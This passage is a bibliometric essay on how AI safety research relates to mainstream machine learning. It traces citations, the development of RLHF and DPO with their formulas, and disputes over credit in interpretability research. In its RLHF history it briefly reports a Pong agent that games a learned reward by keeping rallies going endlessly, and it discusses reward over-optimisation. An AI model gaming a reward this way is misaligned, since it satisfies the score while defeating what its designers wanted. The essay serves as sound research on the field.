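Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, checked the full text of safety papers for references to AI ethics, a different neighbouring field. They added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to the peer-reviewed collection from their earlier study, which gave them 1,780 safety papers. They compared these with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences.

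A language model checked each paper for any mention of the other field and found that 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics, while 75% of ethics papers never mentioned safety. The model also scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined that field's ideas with its own. By those scores, about 87% of the safety papers that mentioned ethics neither engaged with its positions in any depth nor tried to connect the two fields' concerns.

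These results are about ethics, so they don't measure citations between AI safety and machine learning. Ethics is also a much smaller literature, and a paper on making a neural network more robust may have no need to cite it. But 40% of the safety papers in this sample had at least one outside reference, and only about 5% went beyond a passing mention, so counting papers with at least one such reference would be too generous a test.

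### Sorting two reference lists

Citation counts depend heavily on what one counts, as a small example shows. *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, a technical paper about language model safety, lists 121 references in alphabetical order. The table classifies references 57 to 121, the second half of the list, by title and place of publication.

A safety paper is a research paper about attacking AI models, aligning them, or testing whether they can be trusted. A mainstream paper is any other research paper that introduces a machine learning model or appeared at a machine learning conference. Forum posts have their own row, and everything else is "other".

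| Type of reference | By the stated rule | With four borderline papers moved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 10 | 6 |
| Mainstream machine learning papers | 2 | 6 |
| Forum posts | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 53 | 53 |

By the stated rule, 55 of the 65 references (85%) are to works outside the field. The paper looks very open by this measure because it cites many works on statistics, software and citation analysis, which make up most of the 55. If the corpus contained only safety and mainstream machine learning papers, 53 of those 55 references would be excluded and the out-citation rate would be 2 out of 12, or 17%.

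The borderline papers are three on getting models to reveal their training data and one from OpenAI on training language models to follow instructions. Calling all four mainstream would be reasonable, and would raise the rate in the closed corpus from 17% to 50%. This paper has unusually many references to statistics, so its numbers are weak evidence about technical safety papers in general. But the rate for any short list would be similarly sensitive to how the papers are labeled.

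Conceptual papers can have quite different reference lists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about handing alignment research over to AI systems, cites at least five posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, written between 2019 and 2026. It also cites blog posts from Anthropic's alignment team and the safety organisation Redwood Research, and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum.

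A corpus of conference papers would omit all of these, along with the technical paper's references to statistics. The technical paper would then seem more inward-looking than it is, and the conceptual paper could seem more outward-looking.

### What a direct study would need

Silva and Oduro have labelled tens of thousands of papers, and so have the makers of the conference tracker. Their corpora leave out preprints that never reached a conference, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published a collection that includes some. A study could combine these sources if it relabelled every paper by one rule. Otherwise it would mix papers chosen for their topic with papers chosen partly because a safety laboratory produced them.

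The choice of citation index could affect these counts more than any statistical refinement. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) looked for citations among 181 works on getting insights from tables of data. It found 959 links by extracting the reference lists from the papers' PDFs, while Semantic Scholar had 809 and OpenAlex had 109. Adding links that the extraction had missed brought the total to 999, so OpenAlex alone would have left out 89% of them.

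Losses also vary by year. Huang searched Semantic Scholar for all 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found 77% of them. The rate fell from 99% for 2017 to 71% for 2025. If such losses were independent, the index would keep about 70% of the links from 2025 submissions to 2017 ones, but about half of those between two 2025 submissions. Safety papers are mostly recent, so a larger share of the links between them would be lost than of their links to older mainstream work, and the field would look more open to mainstream work than it is. The problem should be smaller for accepted papers, since many of the missing submissions were rejected and never posted elsewhere. A study could extract references from the PDFs of any papers still missing.

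For each year, the study would count references within AI safety, within mainstream machine learning, and from each field to the other, showing self-citations separately. Pugh and colleagues found that citations given and received showed similar patterns in their biological subfields, but this may not hold for AI safety.

Comparing citations from within the corpus with citations from anywhere would also help. *Whose fairness?* (2026) did this for 692 papers on bias in AI and found that the field's main topics ranked in almost the same order on both counts. The same comparison could show, for example, whether safety authors mostly cite work on controlling deceptive models while everyone else cites work on jailbreaks.

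Shuffling the labels within each publication year, as Pugh and colleagues did, would give a null model that corrects for the field's rapid growth. This could reverse the result. Safety papers are 4.2% of the tracker's whole corpus, but their yearly share was 0.7% in 2020 and 2021, 1.0% in 2022, 1.5% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024. If a 2025 paper's references were drawn at random, and equally from those five years, only 1.6% of them would be to safety papers.

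Suppose that mainstream papers from 2025 actually sent 2% of their references to safety. Compared with the whole-corpus share, they would be citing it at about half the chance rate:

2% / 4.2% ≈ 0.48

Compared with the share in the years they were drawing on, they would be citing it slightly more than chance:

2% / 1.6% ≈ 1.2

The same calculations should cover other small topics in the corpus for comparison. This is feasible because Huang has already sorted two-thirds of the ICLR submissions into 113 topics and measured citations between them. The study should also compare company papers with university papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that AI papers funded by large technology companies are more insular than others, so some of AI safety's apparent isolation could come from the large role of company laboratories in the field.

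## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Until someone carries out such a study, the history of a single technique offers partial evidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Its modern form came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Companies now routinely use it or its descendants to build chatbots, so it is the obvious example for anyone who thinks mainstream researchers use safety research.

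### How it works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different goal from helping a user. The new training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
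2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The main model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to earn higher scores.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. For two answers A and B, these numbers imply a probability that a person will prefer A:

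P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a contractor prefers A is 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with the ratings of chess players. Training adjusts the scores to fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The formula comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

In the third step, the main model also pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

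total reward = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave that answer at the start of the step, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the penalty to discourage the model from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

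### Learning rewards before the safety community took an interest

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how to infer the reward an agent is pursuing by watching it behave well. The abstract mentions two uses, teaching machines skilled behaviour and finding out what a natural system is optimising, and neither concerns danger from AI. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) then showed that a learner could perform almost as well as an expert without recovering the expert's exact reward. These appear to be the two papers on inferring goals that were among the most cited in CSET's robotics-centred clusters on reward learning.

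Watching an expert doesn't help with tasks that people can judge but not perform. Another group of researchers therefore asked people to compare a machine's attempts. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives an engineering reason for doing so: designing a reward by hand often takes a lot of knowledge about the task. An undated set of lecture slides, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, gives RLHF as another name for this field, used mostly when training language models.

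In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the safety researchers Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014. They also wrote that they took their way of asking for feedback largely from a third group. They described their main contribution as making the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

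In the experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. With 700 such comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour, one simulated robot learned to do backflips.

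Christiano's team had a safety motive. In their second paragraph, they observe that a simple reward often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what its designers wanted, and they link this to concerns about misaligned AI. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Russell's magazine article "Should we fear supersmart robots?" One of their own experiments produced a mild case of this problem. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, not from people, and the team collected them only at the start of training. An agent trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept rallies going endlessly.

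Of the paper's 45 references, only those three are plainly about danger from AI. Two others are borderline, so at least 40 (89%) are to work outside AI safety, mostly in reinforcement learning and preference learning. Russell is an author of three of the 45: the magazine article, the 2000 paper with Ng, and a 2016 paper on robots that cooperate with people to learn what they want. Because Russell, a founder of the older technical line, had become one of the people warning about AI, it is hard to say which field was borrowing from the other.

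The safety motive was more prominent in OpenAI's announcement than in the paper. The announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), opened by calling the work a step towards building safe AI systems. The paper's abstract mentions neither safety nor misalignment. A classifier that used only titles and abstracts, like those for the two conference corpora, could easily have put the paper in mainstream machine learning.

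### From summaries to chatbots

Other researchers took up the method within reinforcement learning, though it spread much more widely through work on language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites Christiano's paper and several later methods for training simulated agents with fewer comparisons. It also cites *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Jan Leike and others proposed learned rewards as a general route to alignment.

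Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. Readers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers drew on earlier work on ranking search results and on training language systems with human ratings. They also compared the reward model with ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, and so engaged with the metrics literature that, by Gehrmann's count, reward-model papers now seldom cite.

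"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives two reasons for the work. The practical one is that standard training rewards a model for resembling human text, whatever its quality. The other is a longer-term concern that mistakes by misaligned systems will become subtler and more dangerous as the systems become more powerful. The abstract mentions only the practical reason and expresses hope that the results will get machine learning researchers to pay closer attention to the gap between what they train for and what they want.

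InstructGPT extended the method to almost any written request. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two main training runs for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The paper came from OpenAI's alignment team, who described the work as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions and called RLHF a building block in several proposals for controlling superhuman systems. However, much of the evidence concerned whether the models were useful to OpenAI's customers.

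"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the paper that introduced InstructGPT, warns that developers may not adopt alignment techniques that make models much worse at other tasks, a loss it calls an "alignment tax". RLHF reduced InstructGPT's scores on some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered most of the loss.

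In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had contractors judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, the contractors tried to provoke bad answers and marked the worse of each pair. Training on these judgments made small models worse on standard tests but improved large models' results on tasks they attempted without examples. The team hoped that such training would become part of what people mean by a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on. They published comparison data, complained that alignment researchers did not normally do so, and warned that progress would be nearly impossible if knowledge stayed "siloed" in separate organisations.

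At least one of Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike co-wrote each of the four RLHF papers from 2017 to 2022 described here, so many of the citations between them are self-citations. Judging the method's success outside this group requires looking at other people's work.

### Dropping the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is a good test. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues worked at Stanford, and none of them had written any of the four earlier papers. They wanted a simpler alternative to RLHF, because training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated, often unstable and expensive.

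Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a known result about the third step of RLHF. For any reward r, the model that earns the highest total reward after the penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very expensive to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves

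P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β × log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This formula contains only the model's own probabilities. One can therefore train the model directly on the recorded preferences, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. For example, suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has made answer A four times as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The formula then gives a 55% chance that a person prefers A. If people did prefer A, further training will widen the gap.

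With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had only 6 billion parameters. For conversation, Rafailov's team used the comparisons Anthropic had published, which is the kind of reuse Bai's team had hoped for.

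The Stanford paper says much less about danger and cites none of the three works on the dangers of misaligned AI that Christiano's team had cited. Citing InstructGPT, it calls choosing a model's behaviour crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", and its stated aim is to train capable, aligned models.

Christiano's paper is in the list, and Rafailov and colleagues cite it three times in their opening sections. They cite it first to identify RLHF, then as a general method for learning from preferences, next to a paper on robots handing objects to people, and finally as one of several methods that estimate a reward before optimising it. Ouyang and colleagues cite it for at least three purposes: to identify the technique, to describe its origin in simulated robots and games, and to place their own work in the programme to align AI.

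A citation index would store one link from each of these papers to Christiano's. Only the InstructGPT link involves a safety motive, and it's a self-citation because Christiano and Leike are authors of both InstructGPT and the paper it cites. Removing self-citations is normally sensible, but here it would discard that link.

### A count of papers, not of citations

A genealogy of AI safety posted on LessWrong in 2026 shows how quickly interest in these methods grew. Its compiler logged 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and separately counted arXiv papers on 23 research directions. The RLHF count included papers in selected arXiv subject categories whose titles or abstracts mentioned RLHF, reward models, DPO or preference optimisation. A broader search used phrases from across AI safety and counted each matching paper once.

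| Year of submission | Papers matching the RLHF search | Papers matching the broader safety search |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

In four years, the RLHF count grew 71-fold and the broader safety count grew 11-fold. The columns come from different searches, so the RLHF count is not necessarily part of the safety count. The compiler interprets the growth to mean that RLHF became the usual way to finish training a commercial language model and stopped being a safety topic.

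The numbers measure attention, because the search recorded whether a paper used certain words and did not look at its references. A paper that uses RLHF to improve a coding assistant counts the same as one that describes its flaws, and either might cite no safety papers. A robotics paper could also build on Christiano's work without using any of the search terms. The title and abstract of Christiano's paper contain none of the four terms, so the search may have missed the paper that started the modern line of work.

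Some of the growth also comes from changes in vocabulary. The term "DPO" did not exist before 2023, and researchers who once wrote "learning from human preferences" now write "RLHF". The compiler warns that the search terms became broader during the project, that the counts are not bibliometrics, and that the explanations for the trends are interpretation. Still, the method clearly became popular, since changes in wording are unlikely to account for most of a 71-fold rise.

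The evidence that it stopped being a safety topic is much weaker. It is mainly the rising paper count and the fact that the log's last event for reward modelling dates from 2017. But the papers on summarisation, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant all came out later, so the gap in the log may reflect how the compiler filed events. The paper count also doesn't show who wrote the papers or why. Testing the interpretation would require reading a sample of the 1,777 papers from 2025 and recording the reasons they give.

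### What the alignment canon now contains

Smart and colleagues read a sample of papers for their August 2026 study of "values" in alignment research. They followed the citations of four seed papers that they regarded as canonical: Christiano's, InstructGPT, Bai's, and an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar, which was the minimum for selection, so the actual totals may be far higher.

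All four are technical papers from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. In CSET's cluster on AI risk, by contrast, the most-cited works apart from *Concrete Problems* were books about the distant future of AI. Smart's group chose the seeds partly by their own judgement, so the list shows what a group of critics now regards as the core of the field, but it cannot show that these papers have displaced the older works.

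Of the 94 citing papers the study analysed, 82% treated people's preferences as a stand-in for their values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever scores highest on a single scale. Neither figure is surprising, since training against a reward model does both, as the study acknowledges for utility maximisation. The study also reports that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. That figure is less reliable, because pairs of readers agreed on the question only 75% of the time (average Cohen's kappa 0.22), compared with 86% for the question on preferences (kappa 0.47).

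Some of the 94 papers gave catastrophe or superintelligence as a reason for their work, so the original motive had not disappeared. The study doesn't report how many did, because its 13 questions cover whether values are measurable, whose they are and whether they change, but not whether a paper aims to reduce danger from advanced AI.

Even that number would probably have been too high for citing papers in general. The study began with 576 papers that cited at least one of the seeds, but each seed had over 1,000 citations, so the search must have left out most of the citing papers. This was presumably because it required the term "value alignment". Papers that use the safety community's vocabulary are more likely than others to share its concerns.

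### Did the motive travel with the method?

One reading of this history, supported by good evidence, is that safety research feeds mainstream machine learning. Researchers with a declared safety motive made RLHF work at scale and then showed that it improved language models. Researchers outside the safety field adopted it and credited them. By 2025 the general text *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covered DPO alongside RLHF, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) had appeared less than two years after the original DPO paper.

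The safety teams had started from mainstream work, and others might have developed RLHF without them. Akrour's group already had the basic approach in 2012, and another group had trained a summariser on 2,500 human ratings before Stiennon's team began. So RLHF is strong evidence that ideas moved between the two fields in both directions, but weaker evidence that the mainstream depended on the safety community for this one.

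On the second reading, mainstream machine learning adopted the technique without the motive behind it. The Stanford paper fits this reading fairly well, as do the two later works, at least where they explain DPO. *Foundations of Large Language Models* recommends DPO because reliable reward models are hard to train, and the survey recommends it because it is simpler and more stable.

Yet part of the original concern survived. Rafailov's team ask whether DPO suffers from reward over-optimisation, in which a model keeps earning higher scores while its real performance gets worse. Christiano's team had seen the same problem in Pong, but Rafailov's team describe it as an engineering matter. The narrower worry that models may not do what people want seems to have spread widely. There is much less sign that the fear of very powerful misaligned systems spread with it.

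The two readings are compatible because one is about the technique and the other is about the reason for it. The people who developed the method would not necessarily have been disappointed to see others adopt it without sharing their motive, since Ouyang's and Bai's teams both wanted alignment training to require few enough resources, or be useful enough, that developers would choose it anyway.

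A total citation count can't separate the two readings, since both predict a large number, but the sentences around the citations could. A researcher could draw a random sample of mainstream papers that cite Christiano's paper, Bai's paper or InstructGPT, and sort each citing sentence by what it credits: a method, a dataset, general background, a present-day harm such as toxic text, or danger from more advanced AI. The researcher should also check each paper's introduction, which may state a motive without a citation. If 5% of 400 sampled papers mentioned danger from advanced AI, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

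An easier test, using only reference lists, would count how many papers that cite Christiano's also cite *Superintelligence*, *Concrete Problems* or Leike's 2018 agenda. The Stanford paper cites none of these, but the 2023 paper on diverse preferences cites the agenda. Citing the agenda would not prove that an author shared the concerns it describes, but a low rate across thousands of papers would be good evidence that most readers took only the method.

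Either test should treat DPO papers separately, because they may cite only Rafailov's paper. Some labelling rules would count that paper as safety and others as mainstream, and, as with any famous paper, the choice would greatly change the totals. The results should include numbers as well as shares. If 20% of 100 citing papers mention the danger as a motive in one year and 2% of 5,000 do so later, the share has fallen tenfold, but the number of papers has risen from 20 to 100.

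## Interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to explain why a model behaves as it does. Several groups of researchers were already working on it when the safety community took it up, whereas RLHF spread from a few safety teams to the rest of machine learning. The complaint that safety researchers reinvent known methods is about interpretability.

### Several literatures under one name

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the narrower field of mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's internal computations into algorithms that people can understand. Chris Olah, who coined the term, compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program.

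Probing is one of two interpretability methods that come up repeatedly in arguments about credit. Researchers run a model on many inputs and record the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers produces. They then train a small classifier to predict some property of the input from those numbers. If the classifier can tell nouns from verbs, the layer contains that information, although the model may not use it.

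Activation patching tests whether the model does use it. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and saves its activations (the clean run), then gives it "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted run). The researcher repeats the second prompt but replaces the activations of one component with the saved ones. A common score is

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

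where each term is the probability of the answer "Paris" in that run. If the probabilities are 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 70% in the patched run, the component restored 75% of the difference. It therefore probably carries much of the information about the country.

Researchers came to interpretability from at least four directions. In computer vision, the usual method was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a model's answer. NLP researchers had studied what networks learn about grammar since at least 2016, and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. People in explainable AI mostly wanted to justify a model's outputs to users such as doctors. The safety community arrived later, often because its members thought language models might threaten humanity and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Each group has its own standard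 references, so an author who knows one literature well can miss relevant work in another.

### Who cites interpretability work in NLP

The most detailed count comes from NLP and covers conference papers up to 2023. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) started with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They used Semantic Scholar to add the papers that these cite and are cited by, producing a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

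Both conferences sort submissions into subject tracks and have had one for interpretability and analysis since 2020. That track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023. It covers any work that mainly aims to understand NLP models better, including studies of their limits and robustness, so many of its papers have no connection to AI safety.

Within the two conferences, where the organisers' own track labels are available, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, of which 846 came from other interpretability papers:

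in-citation rate = 1 − 846 / 2,283 ≈ 63%

That is almost the same as the invented safety field's 62%. Mosbach and colleagues did not calculate an expected share, but their track sizes allow a rough one. Interpretability accounts for 477 of 6,994 papers, or 6.8%, and supplies 37.1% of the citations to interpretability papers:

37.1% / 6.8% ≈ 5.4

Interpretability papers therefore supply over five times as many of these citations as their numbers would predict. This estimate includes self-citations and assumes that papers in every track cite about the same number of others in the corpus. The other NLP tracks are a better comparison, and interpretability is near the middle of them in the share of its citations that come from its own papers, so it isn't insular by NLP's standards.

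Other tracks cite interpretability papers at very different rates. In the track on large language models, 11.2% of the 723 references were to interpretability papers, about 1.6 times the 6.8% baseline. Among papers on sentiment analysis, the share was 1.3% of 1,828 references, about a fifth of the baseline.

The full graph also shows most citations coming from outside interpretability, but that result depends on a classifier that predicted the tracks of papers from elsewhere. In a hand-labelled sample, it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues think this makes their positive results conservative. Here, however, it probably inflates the outside share, because when the classifier misses an interpretability paper, the study counts that paper's citations to other interpretability work as coming from outside. The 63% figure is more reliable because it doesn't use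 the classifier.

The study compared the popularity of tracks using the citation success index, which is the chance that a random paper from one track has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. In 2023, a random interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better that year. A few famous papers can't produce this result, though they can raise the average citation counts for AI safety.

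Many of the citations are shallow, however. Other researchers cite the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 had no interpretability reference that Semantic Scholar's software marked as highly influential.

Mosbach and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of 456 outside papers that the software marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods, for example to reduce bias. This is good evidence that interpretability research sometimes helps people build things, but the sample included only papers marked as highly influenced by it.

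In a 138-person survey that accompanied the count, 60% of those who did not work on interpretability said the field gave them research ideas. Respondents tended to think that NLP would have progressed more slowly without interpretability research, but not that progress would have been impossible. The people who read and used the most interpretability research rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Respondents were self-selected and 41% were doctoral students, so the survey provides little evidence about industry.

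The study covers NLP before 2024 and started from conferences that the mechanistic community mostly avoided. Its starting set leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as forum posts and Anthropic's own publications. The survey recovered a little of this missing work, since five of the 29 papers that more than one respondent named as an influence were about mechanistic interpretability.

No later study seems to have repeated the citation count. The closest successor is *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), including Mosbach. They cite the 2024 study as showing that interpretability's impact is mostly conceptual, since most citations do not credit it with changing how people train, design or evaluate models. The 2024 abstract emphasised that researchers outside the subfield cite and build on interpretability work. Both descriptions fit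 the data, but the newer one is closer to what critics mean when they call interpretability useless.

Orgad and colleagues also offer a reason for low uptake other than insularity. Developers will adopt interpretability methods only if they beat simpler options, and for many lines of research nobody has shown that they do. One benchmark found that prompting and further training often steer language models better than interpretability methods. If mainstream researchers have read the work and found it unhelpful, publishing it in different venues won't make them cite it.

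Work from a safety-minded laboratory seems to have contributed to a mainstream model design. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", an induction head looks up what followed "A" earlier and predicts "B". According to Orgad and colleagues, this finding directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

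### The dispute over uncited work

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. Strictly, it refers to research that identifies causes and effects inside a network. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use it for the work of a particular community, and others for all interpretability research.

In the third sense, "mechanistic" describes a paper's authors rather than its method, so two papers that use the same method can get different labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through alignment research, and to NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the researchers around ACL.

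Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in work on image recognition, to distinguish his approach from saliency maps. The following year he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Many who followed them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

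When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media about missing references. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one 2023 paper as important but said it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Others wrote that colleagues "reinvent" probing or "rediscover" known results. These posts show that several people were irritated, but not how many mechanistic papers overlooked earlier work.

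Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. An out-citation rate would not reveal this error, because the 2022 paper also came from academic researchers. Popular tutorials also tended to begin their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them could miss the earlier work.

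Machine learning researchers outside safety also neglected NLP. Saphra found that ICML papers in 2020 were more than three times as likely to cite the main computer vision conference as to cite any ACL conference. People who entered interpretability from machine learning may have brought this habit with them.

Defenders of the mechanistic work reply that it addressed different questions. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, they argued that detailed accounts of a network's mechanisms gave deeper insight into its behaviour. The reply is convincing for computer vision, where Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach "crucial and novel", and partly convincing for language models. Earlier studies had described the functions of single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Mechanistic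 researchers also took a particular interest in why one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and in how to separate those concepts.

But the reply doesn't cover the cases that prompted the complaints. NLP researchers had been probing models and intervening on individual neurons for years, and had already argued over whether a successful probe shows anything about what information a model uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that in NLP, unlike in vision, the mechanistic programme continued existing work. Authors who use an old method to answer a new question should still cite the method's source.

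NLP researchers also neglected mechanistic work, and many did not know that the mechanistic community existed, since it worked outside the places they read. Mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

### Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Some of the best-known mechanistic work appeared in Distill, an online journal that operated from 2016 to 2021, rather than at conferences or on forums. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah and his colleagues published their first articles there on circuits, which are groups of connected components that perform a task together. Distill articles could include interactive diagrams that a PDF cannot reproduce. Distill (2018) described its main service as giving legitimacy to unconventional forms of research.

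Distill's articles should be easy to index. Distill was peer reviewed, appeared in Google Scholar and registered with Crossref, which issues permanent identifiers that an index can use to match references to articles. Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe call the circuits articles "blogposts", and a study restricted to conference papers would leave them out.

The journal Distill went on indefinite hiatus in July 2021. Its editors wrote that they had become less sure whether to run a journal or encourage authors to self-publish (Distill, 2021). Olah's group at Anthropic self-published in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series on the company's website that contains both full research papers and short notes.

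The notes are especially hard to treat as citable works. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", and says that some of them will probably never become papers. A researcher who uses one of those results must either cite an informal web page or leave the source uncited.

Even full papers in the series can appear in different forms in a reference list. Saphra and Wiegreffe list *Toy Models of Superposition* as an arXiv preprint, but *Softmax Linear Units* and *Towards Monosemanticity* as blog posts. An index that covers arXiv will have a record for the first and can attach citations to it. For the other two, it needs to cover the website or create a record from other papers' references.

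*Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for interpretability research, took most of the papers for its literature map from OpenAlex but also had to collect research blogs that the usual academic databases do not index.

Citation data can also omit some of the mainstream work that Anthropic's researchers cite on the website. Papers in the series have ordinary reference lists, with entries such as the GPT-3 paper, but an index that extracts references only from PDFs won't include them.

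*Towards Monosemanticity* reported promising results in 2023 with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that ideally each represent one concept. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-up works from 2024, most of them by mechanistic researchers. If a citation index has no record of *Towards Monosemanticity*, it misses many citations between mechanistic works. This makes the field look less self-contained than it is, as missing forum posts also do.

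### Two different counts of 657

The genealogy of AI safety on LessWrong and the AI Safety Research Tracker both count 657 interpretability papers, but the match is a coincidence because they count different things. The genealogy counted arXiv papers from 2025 alone that matched a search for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. The Tracker counted interpretability papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 that its classifier labelled as safety. Many papers will be in both sets.

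Other counts are much lower. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". They note that the index omits blogs and forums, and that many relevant papers don't use the phrase.

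| Source | What it counts | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genealogy | arXiv papers matching the search terms | 2025 | 657 |
| Tracker | Interpretability papers labelled as safety at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 657 |
| *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* | Mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues | 2025 | 100 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science results for the phrase | 2024 | 23 |

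Interpretability is the largest safety topic in the Tracker, with 28% of all safety papers. That share excludes work on explaining narrower models, which the Tracker classifies separately.

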